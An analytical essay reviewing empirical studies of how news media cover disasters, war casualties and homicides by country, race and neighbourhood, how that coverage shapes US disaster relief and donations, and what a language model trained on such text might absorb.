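Eisensee and Strömberg measured whether a disaster got any coverage. Fetzer and Garg measured the percentage change in all articles that mention the country, on any subject. A percentage makes the extra coverage of a distant country look larger, because few articles mention that country to begin with. If German outlets normally publish 100 articles a day that mention Italy and 10 that mention Bangladesh, a 10% rise means ten extra articles about Italy and one about Bangladesh. If 43 deaths in Italy and 100 in Bangladesh both produce that rise, Italy gets 10 ÷ 43 = 0.23 extra articles per death and Bangladesh gets 1 ÷ 100 = 0.01. Italy then gets 23 times as much attention per death,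 compared with 2.3 times on Fetzer and Garg's measure. The article counts are invented, but German newspapers surely write more about Italy than about Bangladesh on an ordinary day.

The calculations behind the ratios also differ. Eisensee and Strömberg extended a fitted line as far as necessary, reaching death tolls far above that of any food shortage in their data. Fetzer and Garg varied the death toll of their imaginary storms within a limited range. They give 10 to 300 as an example, which would limit any ratio to 30. They also set an estimated rise in coverage to zero when they couldn't distinguish it from chance, which removes noise but may also remove small real increases.

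The media also differ. A half-hour broadcast has room for a few foreign stories at most, so a storm in Bangladesh has to displace another story, while a news website can add an article without removing one. American networks in the Cold War may also have had unusual reasons to care about Europe. Neither study applied the same measure to both sets of outlets, which would be needed to tell how much any of this contributed.

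The two comparisons also cover different disasters and media. The 2.3 is for German outlets' coverage of storms in two countries, and the 45 is an average for American television's coverage of all natural disasters on two continents. Neither is a general ratio for news coverage, and quoting either without saying what it measures is misleading.

### National wealth and trade

Africa's low coverage could reflect distance, race, poverty or a lack of reporters on the ground, and a regression on continents can't separate these explanations. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* examined this question using 188 natural disasters and 282 terrorist attacks from the first half of 2020. The researchers searched about 42 million articles in English, Spanish and French by keyword, then asked a language model whether each remaining article discussed the event, which left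 27,441 articles.

The results for single disasters show how loosely stories follow deaths:

| Disaster (2020) | Deaths | Articles | Articles per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclone Amphan, India | 90 | 2,723 | 30 |
| Taal volcano, Philippines | 1 | 2,617 | 2,617 |
| Earthquake, Puerto Rico | 2 | 1,690 | 845 |
| Cyclone Amphan, Bangladesh | 26 | 1,437 | 55 |
| Elazığ earthquake, Turkey | 41 | 1,100 | 27 |
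| Storm Gloria, Spain | 4 | 1,046 | 262 |

The Taal eruption got almost as many articles as the cyclone in India, which killed 90 times as many people. Some of that attention was reasonable, because Taal is close to Manila and the eruption threatened far more people than it killed. The table includes only the most covered disasters with a recorded death toll, so it leaves out the many deaths that got no attention.

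The researchers found that a country's national income mattered for American coverage, but being in Africa or Europe made no significant difference after accounting for income and other factors. They estimate that a disaster in Nigeria must kill 10 times as many people as one in Russia to get the same American coverage. For terrorist attacks, the ratio is 21. Media in all three languages also gave more coverage to attacks in countries that traded heavily with their own.

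This suggests that the old gap between Africa and Europe was partly a gap between poor and rich countries, but the evidence is not strong. Africa has few rich countries and Europe few poor ones, so a regression cannot easily separate the effect of income from that of continent. The study also covers only six months, which included the beginning of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the researchers filled in missing death tolls with an average.

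British newspapers show a similar pattern. Kong and Purves, in *Analyzing Geographic Bias of Newspaper Articles Reporting Global Climate Disasters*, found that attention followed economic wealth more closely than actual disasters. Detailed place names appeared almost exclusively in articles about Europe, while articles about other places often named only the country.

### Landslides in German newspapers

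In *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands*, Madureira, Niekler and colleagues (2026) studied only landslides, which removes differences between kinds of disaster, such as earthquakes and famines. They collected 54,806 German-language articles about landslides outside Germany, published between 2000 and 2024, and used a language model to identify the countries where the landslides happened. They then grouped the articles into 4,567 "news events", each a run of coverage of landslides in one country with no gap longer than four days.

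Europe accounted for 36% of the news events but 8% of the landslides in EM-DAT, while Asia had 32% of the news events and 53% of the landslides. High-income countries had 48% of the news events and 17% of the landslides. Italy, Switzerland and Austria ranked highest, ahead of China, India and the Philippines.

The gap is probably not due to small landslides being more common in Europe. Madureira and colleagues raise the possibility that EM-DAT leaves out small landslides that German newspapers report, such as rocks blocking a road in the Alps. But when they compared the news with a World Bank model that estimates the number of landslides of any severity in each country, Europe's share of landslides was again only 8%. The gap may well exist because the newspapers report small landslides in Europe but not in Asia, which would still be unequal attention to landslides, though not to deaths.

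German newspapers seem to report many minor landslides nearby and fewer but larger ones far away. The 153 news events in the Philippines averaged 28 articles each, compared with 12 for Switzerland and 2 for the Czech Republic. Asia got more attention than Europe in most of the main outlets when measured by articles instead of news events. The study has no death tolls, so it cannot be used to calculate an equal-coverage casualty ratio, and its results may reflect German interest in roads across the Alps more than German views of deaths abroad.

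Madureira and colleagues compared each country's rank in the news with its record in EM-DAT, and found that most countries got roughly the coverage that their number of landslides would predict. This was true of 85% of countries in the Global South. Only 3% of countries there got clearly more coverage than predicted, compared with 44% in the Global North.

### Each region follows its own disasters

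The reversal between German and Indian media is part of a wider pattern. In *Understanding News Geography and Major Determinants of Global News Coverage of Disasters*, Kwak and An (2014) analysed 195,513 records of natural and man-made disasters from April 2013 to July 2014. The records came from GDELT, which monitors news in more than 100 languages and automatically extracts events from it. Kwak and An divided 10,009 news outlets into seven world regions.

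Outlets in every region gave extra attention to their own region's disasters. Kwak and An measured whether disasters that got a lot of coverage in one region also got a lot in another. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, where 1 means that two regions ranked all disasters in the same order. North American coverage had almost no correlation with coverage in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa. The median disaster appeared in the news of just one country.

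Even this probably overstates how far news of disasters travels, because GDELT identifies disasters from news reports and so omits any that nobody reported. On the other hand, GDELT counts an event again on each day it is in the news, so one long disaster can supply many records, which may lower the correlations.

Kwak and An also tried to predict how many countries would report a disaster. Features of the country and the disaster together explained about 7% of the variation. Adding whether one of the three big news agencies (Agence France-Presse, Associated Press or Reuters) had reported it raised this to 25%. Few outlets can afford correspondents everywhere, so they depend on agency reports. But agencies also choose stories they expect their customers to want, so some of the 18 extra percentage points must reflect how newsworthy the disaster already was.

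If the agencies have this much influence, their choices affect training text more than any single newspaper's do. Hundreds of websites may carry versions of the same agency report, while a local report on another disaster appears once, in one language.

### How far death tolls drive coverage

Deaths increase coverage. In Eisensee and Strömberg's regression, going from 10 deaths to 10,000 raises the chance of coverage by 42 percentage points, about the same as the 40-point gap between an epidemic and an earthquake. The number of people affected matters less, with a tenfold increase adding only 3 points. Fetzer and Garg found that coverage rose with deaths across their sample of countries, and that the relative effect was strongest where the media otherwise paid little attention to disasters abroad.

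The share of variation in coverage that deaths explain depends on whether a study looks at country averages or individual disasters. In the study of critical events, deaths were the strongest predictor of American disaster coverage in a regression that accounted for 60% of the variation. But that regression used the average number of stories per disaster for each country, and averaging removes most of the chance variation in whether a particular storm makes the news. Fetzer and Garg looked at how individual countries covered individual disasters, and found that deaths, duration and the kind of disaster together accounted for about 12% of the variation. Ties between countries accounted for 0.5% on their own, but adding them to the disaster's own features raised the total to 19%. Kwak and An found only a marginal effect for the number of people involved, but their count combined the dead with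 the wounded, the kidnapped and protesters.

An editor's choice about any one disaster is mostly unpredictable from these studies, but average coverage across many disasters rises with the death toll. Because a language model learns from a very large number of articles, these averages probably affect it more than chance variation in single cases.

The averages convey scale poorly. One more death raises the chance of American television coverage by about 0.6 percentage points when a disaster has killed 10 people, but by only about 0.0006 points when it has killed 10,000. Someone who knew disasters only by how often they appeared on the news could learn which were deadlier, but would greatly underestimate how much deadlier.

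## How news and online posts describe the dead

Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues (2021) found in *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* that the wording of news gets slightly less negative as the death toll rises. They were testing whether readers could learn from an article's wording that 10,000 deaths are far worse than 10, even if the number of stories conveys scale poorly.

### Tone and the death toll

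Bhatia and colleagues searched 1.8 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, 5.5 million online news articles from 2010 to 2016, and 73 million comments from Reddit's forums on politics and world news. Their program looked for a number followed by one of 130 phrases such as "people died", and found about 118,000 matching texts. Two people checked samples and found that the program had the right number of deaths in 94% to 98% of them, depending on the collection.

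The researchers scored the texts using an existing set of Americans' ratings of nearly 14,000 English words. Valence is how positive or negative a word is, on a scale from 1 to 9. "Vacation" has a valence of 8.53 and "rapist" 1.30. The valence of a text is the average for all its rated words, leaving out the numbers and the death phrases. Arousal, which is how intense or exciting a word is, is scored the same way.

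In both news collections, valence was lowest in texts that mentioned 10 to 99 deaths. Among texts that mentioned any deaths, it was highest in those that mentioned 1,000 or more. On Reddit, valence did not change systematically with the toll. Arousal was lower for tolls of 1,000 or more than for tolls under 100 in all three collections.

An earthquake usually kills more people than a murderer does, so the kind of event could explain this pattern. Bhatia and colleagues therefore ran a regression that controlled for 16 words indicating the kind of event, such as "murder", "famine" and "flood", and for which of the 130 death phrases the text used. The table shows some of the results in points on the nine-point scale.

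| Change in valence | New York Times | Online news | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 deaths instead of 10 | +0.02 | +0.03 | no reliable change |
| Text mentions an earthquake | +0.06 | +0.08 | no reliable change |
| Text mentions murder | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Text mentions terrorism | −0.08 | −0.09 | −0.23 |

The first row is the published coefficients, 0.0031 and 0.0047 per unit of the natural logarithm of deaths, multiplied by ln(1,000), or 6.9. These effects are tiny, equivalent to replacing two or three very negative words (rated 2) with neutral ones (rated 5) in a text with 300 rated words. The death toll and the kinds of event together explain 1% of the variation in valence in the New York Times and 2% in online news.

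The effect seems to be real. Its direction in the news collections stayed the same in six further checks, which included scoring only the words within 750 characters of the death phrase and dropping texts that mentioned a single death. But the study's title claims too much, because the scores measure vocabulary and, as Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge, do not directly capture what a writer felt. An article that mentions thousands of deaths may spend most of its length on diplomacy, history or relief work, which writers describe in calmer words than a murder scene.

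Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling per victim as the number of victims grows, and it can occur without the tone becoming less negative. If a text about 10,000 deaths is as negative as one about 10, it has a thousandth as much negativity per victim. However, an average on a nine-point scale can't become a thousand times more negative, so dividing negativity by deaths would suggest numbing whatever people felt, and the only informative result is whether the tone becomes more or less negative as deaths increase.

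A language model trained on these texts would predict tone better from the kind of death than from the number of dead. In the New York Times, valence is 0.14 points lower when a text mentions terrorism than when it mentions an earthquake, which is more than six times the effect of a thousandfold difference in deaths. As with Isch's tone scores, vocabulary may account for part of that gap, because the word "terrorism" itself counts toward the valence score.

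The model would also see mostly small death tolls in the news. Between 44% and 48% of news texts mention fewer than ten deaths, and only 3% to 4% mention 1,000 or more. On Reddit, 39% of comments mention 1,000 or more, but over a quarter give a figure of exactly one million, often to exaggerate what some policy will do rather than to report actual deaths.

### Individuals and groups in the Gaza war

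A news article can describe a victim as a person with a name, an age and a family, or only as part of a total. The choice matters because people tend to give more to one described person than to people presented as a statistic. Psychologists call this the identified victim effect, and researchers have looked for it in language models too.

AlShebli, Salvador Casara and Maass (2025), in *Media Coverage of War Victims*, compared the two kinds of description in 14,280 articles from the first year of the war that began with the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. They used a language model to find every mention of civilians suffering hardship and label it as Israeli or Palestinian, and as individual or collective. An individual mention had to describe one person's experience, such as a woman visiting a kibbutz for its anniversary when attackers murdered her husband. Death tolls and sentences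 like "Gazans are dying of starvation" counted as collective.

| Outlet | Individual mentions per 100 collective, Israelis | Individual mentions per 100 collective, Palestinians | Odds of an individual mention for Palestinians, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 16 | 8 | 39% lower |
| CNN | 13 | 9 | 27% lower |
| BBC | 20 | 12 | 14% lower |
| Al Jazeera English | 7 | 9 | no reliable difference |

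The three Western outlets together mentioned Palestinians collectively more often than Israelis (about 31,900 times against 20,800), but mentioned individual Palestinians less often than individual Israelis (2,872 against 3,339).

The adjustment accounts for the tendency of mentions in the same article to resemble each other. It makes a big difference for the BBC, where the unadjusted odds are 43% lower for Palestinians. A few articles that mention many individual Israelis, such as reports on released hostages, may account for much of the BBC's gap.

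The table compares each side's individual mentions with its own collective mentions, so its figures don't depend on a view about how much coverage each side should have had. Other results in the study do, because they compare coverage with casualties. Palestinians suffered about 20 times as many deaths and injuries as Israelis that year. Al Jazeera published about eight stories about individual Palestinian casualties for each Israeli one, the BBC and CNN about one, and the New York Times 0.8. Per casualty, Israelis got about 2.5 times as many individual stories in Al Jazeera, 20 times as many in the BBC and CNN, and 25 times as many in the New York Times.

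AlShebli and colleagues call the casualty count a crude baseline. They would expect October 7 to get extra attention because it was a sudden mass killing and the start of the war, but not enough to make the two sides nearly equal. The disaster studies are another reason to expect a ratio below 20 to 1, since coverage in those studies grew much more slowly than deaths.

The researchers also report that 92% of the Western outlets' stories about Israeli casualties related to October 7, and they argue that the outlets returned to the attack most often when Palestinian deaths were peaking. The evidence for this is weaker. A caption describes the 92% as stories mentioning October 7 or hostages, and Hamas held hostages throughout the year, so some of these stories reported new events. Across days with many Palestinian deaths, the correlation between deaths and October 7 stories was 0.8, but both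 were presumably most frequent early in the war, which could produce a correlation even if the two were not linked.

In a stricter test, AlShebli and colleagues modelled how often each outlet should have mentioned each side's casualty figures in a given week. Their model starts from that week's casualties, doubles the expected mentions after a sharp rise and assumes that older coverage fades. By this standard, the Palestinian share of mentions was on average about 31 percentage points too low at the BBC and 13 points too low at Al Jazeera.

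These gaps depend on debatable assumptions. The researchers themselves chose how quickly coverage fades, carrying over 60% of Palestinian coverage and 80% of Israeli coverage from one week to the next. The printed formula also multiplies by each side's actual mentions instead of its casualties. This is presumably a misprint, because otherwise the baseline would depend on the coverage being tested. A more basic problem is that many war reports include a background paragraph giving both sides' death tolls, which adds one mention for each side whether the toll is 1,200 or 40,000.

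In the study, a language model rated how vividly each individual story expressed emotion, from 1 to 3, and the researchers added up the ratings for each side within an article. Palestinian stories scored higher on average, though by less in the New York Times. Scores in the Western outlets swung sharply towards Israelis in late November 2023, when Hamas released hostages, and in late August 2024, around the deaths of six other hostages. Because the ratings were added rather than averaged, the scores depend on the number of stories as well as their vividness. For example, three Palestinian stories rated 2 would score six points and two Israeli stories rated 2 would score four, although all five are equally vivid.

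The BBC cited a source for 51% of the numbers it gave for Palestinian victims and 17% of those for Israeli victims. The gap was smaller at CNN (50% and 26%) and the New York Times (43% and 26%), and smallest at Al Jazeera (30% and 27%). The BBC also used the phrase "Hamas-run health ministry" 799 times in sentences about Palestinian victims. AlShebli and colleagues classify this phrase as casting doubt, but it also accurately describes who controls the ministry. They accept that caution about wartime figures is justified, and point out that Israeli officials revised their own figures for months and that independent researchers supported the ministry's figures.

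A model trained to predict these articles would learn to name a ministry after a Palestinian death toll more often than after an Israeli one. It might then treat Palestinian figures as less certain, which would be a skewed belief about evidence and not a lower weight on Palestinian lives. The stories about individuals are more relevant to the weight a model gives to lives. In a tribute to Hersh Goldberg-Polin, one of the six hostages, The New York Times wrote that he loved soccer and music and was passionate about geography. Details like these made up a larger share of the Western outlets' text about Israelis than of their text about Palestinians.

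The study covers one war and no conservative outlets. Without a similar analysis of another war, such as the one in Ukraine, it is hard to know whether the pattern is specific to Israelis and Palestinians.

### Victims of the same crime

Israelis and Palestinians suffered in different ways and in very different numbers, which makes it harder to compare how journalists described them. Studies of homicide avoid much of this difficulty because all the victims died from the same kind of crime.

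For *Whose Lives Matter?* (2021), White, Stuart and Morrissey spent two years reading 2,245 articles about the 762 people murdered in Chicago in 2016 and checked the details against police records. White victims got an average of 3.8 articles each, Black victims 2.8 and Hispanic victims 2.6 (Stanford University, *Stanford researchers find news coverage in Chicago disproportionately devalues Black and Hispanic lives*, 2020). White victims thus got about 1.5 times as much coverage per death as Hispanic victims, compared with ratios in the hundreds between homicide and heart disease.

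The descriptions differed more than the counts. White and colleagues recorded whether the coverage showed "complex personhood", meaning it mentioned the victim's life as a parent, friend or community member. It did so for about 35% of victims in majority-white neighbourhoods, 17% in majority-Black ones and 18% in majority-Hispanic ones. Victims in majority-white neighbourhoods also got about 450 more words of coverage on average than those in majority-Black ones.

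The Marshall Project's *When Does Murder Make The News?* (2020) gives the example of Raymond Griffin, who was shot on a porch. The Chicago Sun-Times reported his age, wound, hospital and time of death, and that he lived on the same block. An online memorial described him as a father of two with a "funny and crazy" personality. In another case, a teacher described a white teenage victim as "bright and funny and capable".

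Only about 30 of the victims (4%) were white, so a few heavily covered murders could have raised their average considerably. Chicago is also so segregated that few white victims died in Black neighbourhoods and few Black victims in white ones, which makes the effects of race and place hard to separate. Place seems to matter separately from race, since The Marshall Project reports that murders in mostly white neighbourhoods got the most coverage whatever the victim's race. The differences remained after White and colleagues controlled for each neighbourhood's homicide rate, so the rarity of murder in white neighbourhoods does not fully explain them.

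White victims account for 4% of the deaths and roughly 5% of the articles, so counting articles by race alone would show hardly any skew. A model trained on the articles could still learn that a murder in a white neighbourhood is about twice as likely to lead to some mention of the victim's family or friends.

Bagley, Burtner and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying racial disparities in media representations of gun violence at scale*, showed that a language model can pick up differences of this kind. They matched 35,991 American articles to individual shootings between 2014 and 2023, and trained a model to guess from an article whether the shooting happened in a mostly white neighbourhood or one where most residents were people of colour. They removed people's names and explicit references to race, and chose articles about similar shootings from both kinds of neighbourhood. The model was right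 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Place names may have helped, since the researchers mention removing only personal names and racial information.

The national results for victims are less clear than those for Chicago. Articles about neighbourhoods of colour were more likely to name the victim, but articles about white neighbourhoods mentioned a named victim more often. Articles also portrayed victims in neighbourhoods of colour as more criminal. Sympathetic detail differed most clearly in the coverage of shooters, whom articles about white neighbourhoods more often presented as complex people. UC Davis' *Research Suggests Nationwide Racial Bias in Media Reporting on Gun Violence* quotes one article that called a shooter "a former Marine who suffered from a traumatic brain injury". If a language model learned to treat names and biographies as signs of whose life matters,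 its output would sometimes be sympathetic to the killer.

A mass shooting in a white neighbourhood got about ten articles and one in a neighbourhood of colour got four, but shootings involving police got more coverage when they happened in neighbourhoods of colour.

### Access and sourcing

Some of these differences may depend on whom reporters could reach rather than whom editors valued. Israel kept international reporters out of Gaza except for visits under military control, so foreign outlets relied almost entirely on local journalists there. Reporters usually need to speak with relatives to write a biography, but they can report a death toll from an official statement alone. Restricted access could explain much of the gap in individual stories. It does not easily explain why the adjusted gap was nearly three times as large at the New York Times as at the BBC, since both faced the same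 restrictions.

Staffing limited murder coverage in Chicago. Peter Nickeas, who covered violence for the Chicago Tribune, told The Marshall Project that no news organisation could keep up with 800 murders. *Which deaths count?*, a study based on interviews with 58 crime journalists in 40 local newsrooms, found that they broadly agreed on what good homicide coverage looks like but often lacked the resources for it. They disagreed about what to do instead. Covering only some murders leaves many deaths unacknowledged, mainly those of Black victims, while covering every murder briefly can stigmatise the neighbourhoods where most of them happen. Some journalists preferred to cover every murder because they did not trust anyone to choose among them.

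Sources also affect vocabulary. In *Quantifying Media Representation Dynamics Across 25 Years of News Reporting on Policing-related Deaths*, Samir, Dhillon and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,000 Canadian articles about people who died in encounters with police or in custody. They trained a language model to label each paragraph as giving an official's point of view, a civilian's or neither. Officials included police, coroners, prosecutors and oversight agencies, while civilians included relatives, witnesses and the family's lawyers. In the median article, 33% of the paragraphs gave an official's point of view and 12% gave a civilian's.

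The officials' paragraphs contained more procedural words, such as "assign" and "preside", and the civilians' paragraphs more emotional ones, such as "hope" and "grieve". An article that relies on a police press release will therefore sound detached even if its writer feels strongly about the death. Outlets gave officials similar amounts of space but differed widely in how much they gave civilians. The median Toronto Star article gave civilians 23% of its paragraphs, while the median article at Global News, which publishes shorter, faster reports, gave them none.

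Reliance on officials can't explain all the differences between neighbourhoods, however. Bagley and colleagues found that articles about shootings in neighbourhoods of colour had more numbers and a more formal style, as one would expect of reports based on police statements. But quotes from police and local politicians were more common in articles about white neighbourhoods.

A closed border, a small newsroom and an editor's indifference can all produce the same words in a language model's training text. If the model reproduces the pattern, that is therefore weak evidence that it has absorbed anyone's view of whose life matters. What it learns may also depend on when the text was written. In the Canadian articles, the civilian share rose sharply from 2020, during a national debate about police misconduct, and peaked at 30% in 2023 before falling towards its earlier level in 2024 and 2025.

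## What coverage does to disaster relief and donations

In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at Heritage High School near Atlanta, a month after the massacre at Columbine High School. American network news covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm that killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. Two days later, the American ambassador, Richard Celeste, declared that storm a disaster, and its victims received US relief. He did not declare the 1999 storm a disaster, and its victims received no relief from the US government.

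Eisensee and Strömberg open their study with these two storms. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the storms may have differed in ways that the death tolls don't show, such as damage to crops. In the rest of the study, they look for the same effect across the 5,212 disasters whose television coverage they measured.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Disasters covered on television news were 29 percentage points more likely to get American relief than uncovered disasters of the same kind, after adjusting for country, year and month. This difference could arise even if coverage had no effect on relief. For example, a flood that ruins a harvest may attract both reporters and aid workers, even if it kills no more people than another flood. Also adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected cuts the difference to between 13 and 16 points, but no database records everything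 that makes a disaster severe.

Officials can also cause coverage. The political scientist Jonathan Mermin found that influential politicians had spoken about the crisis in Somalia before television networks decided to cover it, although the American intervention there in 1992 is a famous example of television supposedly driving foreign policy.

To measure how coverage affects relief, Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changes coverage and has no other connection to relief, which economists call an instrumental variable. They used two, the Olympic Games and news pressure (the minutes of a news broadcast given to the top three stories). The Olympics, for example, can take up news time that an earthquake in Peru would otherwise get, but they don't change the damage it does.

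The study records whether each disaster got any relief from the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance (OFDA), part of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), but not how much. The ambassador to the affected country usually decided whether to declare a disaster. A declaration released up to $25,000 at once, and USAID could then add more. OFDA helped in 19% of the disasters. It supplied only about a fifth of American disaster relief, but some food aid also depended on its declarations.

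### From competing news to relief

Network news ran an average of 3.6 stories a day about the Olympics during the Games, and 448 of the disasters happened close enough to an Olympics to compete with it for coverage. News pressure reflects other big stories. On the day O.J. Simpson was acquitted of murder in 1995, the top three segments averaged 16.5 minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

Competing news reduced relief as well as coverage:

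| Change | Chance of coverage | Chance of relief |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes of news pressure | 4 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Disaster during the Olympics | 5 points lower | 6 points lower |

If competing news affects relief only by pushing disasters off the air, the effect of coverage on relief is the fall in relief divided by the fall in coverage. For each extra minute of news pressure, the chance of coverage fell by 1.63 percentage points and the chance of relief fell by 1.19. Dividing 1.19 by 1.63 gives 0.73, an estimated increase of 73 points in the chance of relief when a disaster is covered. The same calculation for the Olympics gives about 114 points, an imprecise estimate, since a probability can't rise by more than 100 points.

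Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points, using both variables together and controlling for the numbers killed and affected. The standard error is 25 points, so the 95% range runs from about 18 points to more than 100, the largest effect possible. Coverage very probably affected whether these disasters received relief, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

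The method also requires that disasters during busy news periods are no less severe than others. Eisensee and Strömberg found no reliable relationship between either variable and the number of people killed or affected.

### How the effect can be both 16 and 68 points

The 16-point estimate is an upper limit on the average effect across all disasters, because unmeasured severity probably inflates the adjusted correlation. The 68-point estimate applies only to disasters that the networks would cover on a quiet news day but skip on a busy one.

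Suppose that out of 100 disasters, the networks would always cover 10, never cover 80, and cover the other 10 only when there is little competing news. Suppose also that relief would come only with coverage for 7 of those last 10 disasters and for 5 of the other 90. Coverage then raises the chance of relief by 12 percentage points on average across all 100 disasters, but by 70 points for the 10 that depend on competing news. A comparison based on the Olympics can measure only the 70-point effect, because the Olympics don't change the coverage of the other 90 disasters.

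News coverage probably affects relief more in borderline disasters, because coverage and relief both depend on things like the death toll and the kind of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg used these features to predict each disaster's chance of coverage. OFDA helped in 80% of the disasters with a predicted chance above 90%, and in only 10% of those with a chance below 10%. A disaster as large as the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received relief without any news coverage, and a minor landslide would probably have received none even if it had been covered.

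They also tested this more directly by checking whether the correlation between coverage and relief was stronger for disasters with about an even chance of coverage. It was 23 points for those disasters and roughly zero for disasters that were certain to be covered or certain not to be. The pattern fits their explanation, but 23 is much less than 68. They point out that a predicted chance is a coarse way to identify disasters that could have been covered or not. The 68 may also be too high, since its 95% range includes 23.

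### How many more deaths a busy news period requires

Eisensee and Strömberg also express the effect in deaths. In their regression, the chance of relief rises by 0.0442 for each unit of the natural logarithm of the death toll and falls by 0.0078 for each minute of news pressure. News pressure ranged from 4.42 to 14.19 minutes, a difference of 9.77. For two disasters at these extremes to have the same chance of relief, the effect of the extra deaths must cancel the effect of the extra minutes:

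0.0442 × ln(ratio of deaths) = 0.0078 × 9.77 = 0.0762

A disaster in the busiest news period needs about 5.6 times as many deaths as one in the quietest, since ln(ratio) = 0.0762 ÷ 0.0442 = 1.72 and exp(1.72) ≈ 5.6. By the same method, a disaster during the Olympics needs about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day.

This ratio is very uncertain, like the equal-coverage casualty ratios. The standard error of the 0.0078 is 0.0040, which alone gives the ratio a 95% range of about 1 to 32. The 5.6 also comes from comparing the two most extreme periods in 34 years. For a more typical difference of 2.4 minutes, the ratio is only about 1.5.

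### Whether the events distracted officials

The division that produced the 68 points is invalid if competing events also reduce relief in ways other than by reducing news coverage. For example, an official absorbed in the O.J. Simpson trial might neglect a flood whether or not the networks covered it.

The Olympics are less likely than wars and scandals to take up officials' time, although some Games caused political disputes that could have done so. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore removed the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, and the estimated effect on relief hardly changed. They also tried the World Series, the annual baseball championship, which has even less to do with foreign policy. The estimates were about as large as those for the Olympics, but too uncertain to rule out chance.

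To test news pressure, they dropped disasters from the third of each year with the busiest news. The September 11 attacks may well have distracted officials from natural disasters, but officials seem unlikely to become more generous in a slow news week except because a disaster gets on the news. In the remaining data, the estimated effect of coverage was 85 points, with a standard error of 46. This test is weak because news pressure and the Olympics no longer predicted coverage well. Their F-statistic, the usual measure of predictive strength, was 3.4, and researchers generally want at least 10.

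A further test found no significant difference between the estimates based on the Olympics and those based on news pressure. This is mildly reassuring, but the estimates could also be similar if both kinds of event distracted officials to a similar degree.

Distraction seems a less likely explanation than coverage. An ambassador works in the affected country and presumably hears about a deadly storm from embassy staff, so the Olympics would have to be very distracting to keep the ambassador from declaring a disaster. The effect may not come from television alone, since the Olympics also push disasters out of newspapers.

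Eisensee and Strömberg don't establish why coverage matters to officials. Viewers may lobby their representatives, or politicians may want credit for responding to a disaster the public has seen. Officials may also take coverage as a sign that the public already cares about the disaster, or the coverage itself may make people care.

### Death tolls also affect relief

A tenfold increase in deaths raised the chance of relief by about 10 percentage points, so going from 10 deaths to 10,000 added about 30 points, nearly twice the maximum average effect of coverage. A tenfold increase in people affected raised the chance of relief almost as much, but raised the chance of coverage by only 3 points. Relief therefore responded to survivors in need much more than television did. Some of this may be circular, because relief workers often collect disaster data, and USAID is one of its main suppliers.

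Relief also followed a different order from coverage across kinds of disaster:

| Kind of disaster | Average deaths | Share covered | Share given relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 18,657 | 4% | 30% |
| Volcano | 853 | 30% | 27% |
| Flood | 170 | 9% | 22% |
| Earthquake | 1,522 | 33% | 21% |
| Storm | 646 | 14% | 17% |
| Food shortage | 4,293 | 3% | 13% |
| Fire | 19 | 14% | 13% |
| Epidemic | 249 | 2% | 12% |
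| Landslide | 84 | 7% | 6% |
| Cold wave | 103 | 6% | 1% |

Droughts got relief more often than earthquakes did, although the networks covered earthquakes eight times as often. Infestations, such as locust swarms, got relief most often, 68% of the time. OFDA evidently did not rely only on television news for information about disasters.

Eisensee and Strömberg conclude that coverage brings extra relief to victims of volcanoes and earthquakes and leaves less for victims of epidemics, droughts, cold waves and food shortages. The table is compatible with the first part, since earthquakes might have got relief even less often without their coverage. The second part depends on OFDA's budget. If money was short, helping one country might have left less for another, but their regressions don't test this.

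### Favouritism in the affected country

Politics affects relief too. Bommer, Dreher and Perez-Alvarez (2019), in *Home Bias in Humanitarian Aid*, studied how the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance responded to 6,228 sudden natural disasters in 50 countries between 1964 and 2017. When a disaster hit the birth region of the country's leader, the United States gave 45% to 85% more money.

Leaders may come from richer or more disaster-prone regions, so Bommer and colleagues compared disasters in the same area when a leader from there was in power and when one was not. The effect was stronger in countries with weak bureaucracies and governance, where leaders can presumably divert money more easily. American commercial and political interests in a country did not detectably change the size of the effect, although Bommer and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which donors' political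 interests influenced humanitarian aid more generally.

The leader's birth region affected the amount of relief but not the chance of getting any. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to how OFDA made decisions. The ambassador first declared a disaster, and USAID and the local mission then settled any further assistance. This second step may have given the host government more opportunity to influence the amount. Eisensee and Strömberg looked only at whether relief came at all, so the two studies suggest that news coverage and favouritism may affect different stages of the process.

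An agency that trained a model to imitate its past relief decisions could pass both effects on to the model, even if it removed every news article from the training text.

### Private donations

Private donors can respond to a broadcast within minutes. The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 left nearly 230,000 people dead or missing. *Media Coverage and Charitable Giving After the 2004 Tsunami* (Brown and Minty, 2006) compares daily online donations to eight American charities over the next 100 days with the time that the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news spent on the tsunami each day, allowing for the usual decline in giving as weeks pass.

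Brown and Minty found that each extra minute of coverage raised that day's donations by about 13% of a charity's daily average, and that a typical 700-word story in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal raised them by about 18%. These percentages are approximate because they come from averages pooled across charities that received from $172 to $175,339 a day.

Like Eisensee and Strömberg, Brown and Minty had to separate cause from effect, because charities advertised while the tsunami was in the news and a few articles were about the donations themselves. They used news of the Iraq war as an instrumental variable, since more minutes on Iraq left fewer for the tsunami and none of the eight charities worked in Iraq. The estimate stayed at about 13%. It was similar, though less certain, when they used the number of American military casualties instead. The Iraq war is a less convincing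 instrument than the Olympics, which Eisensee and Strömberg used, because a day of heavy American losses could affect people's willingness to give to a foreign cause.

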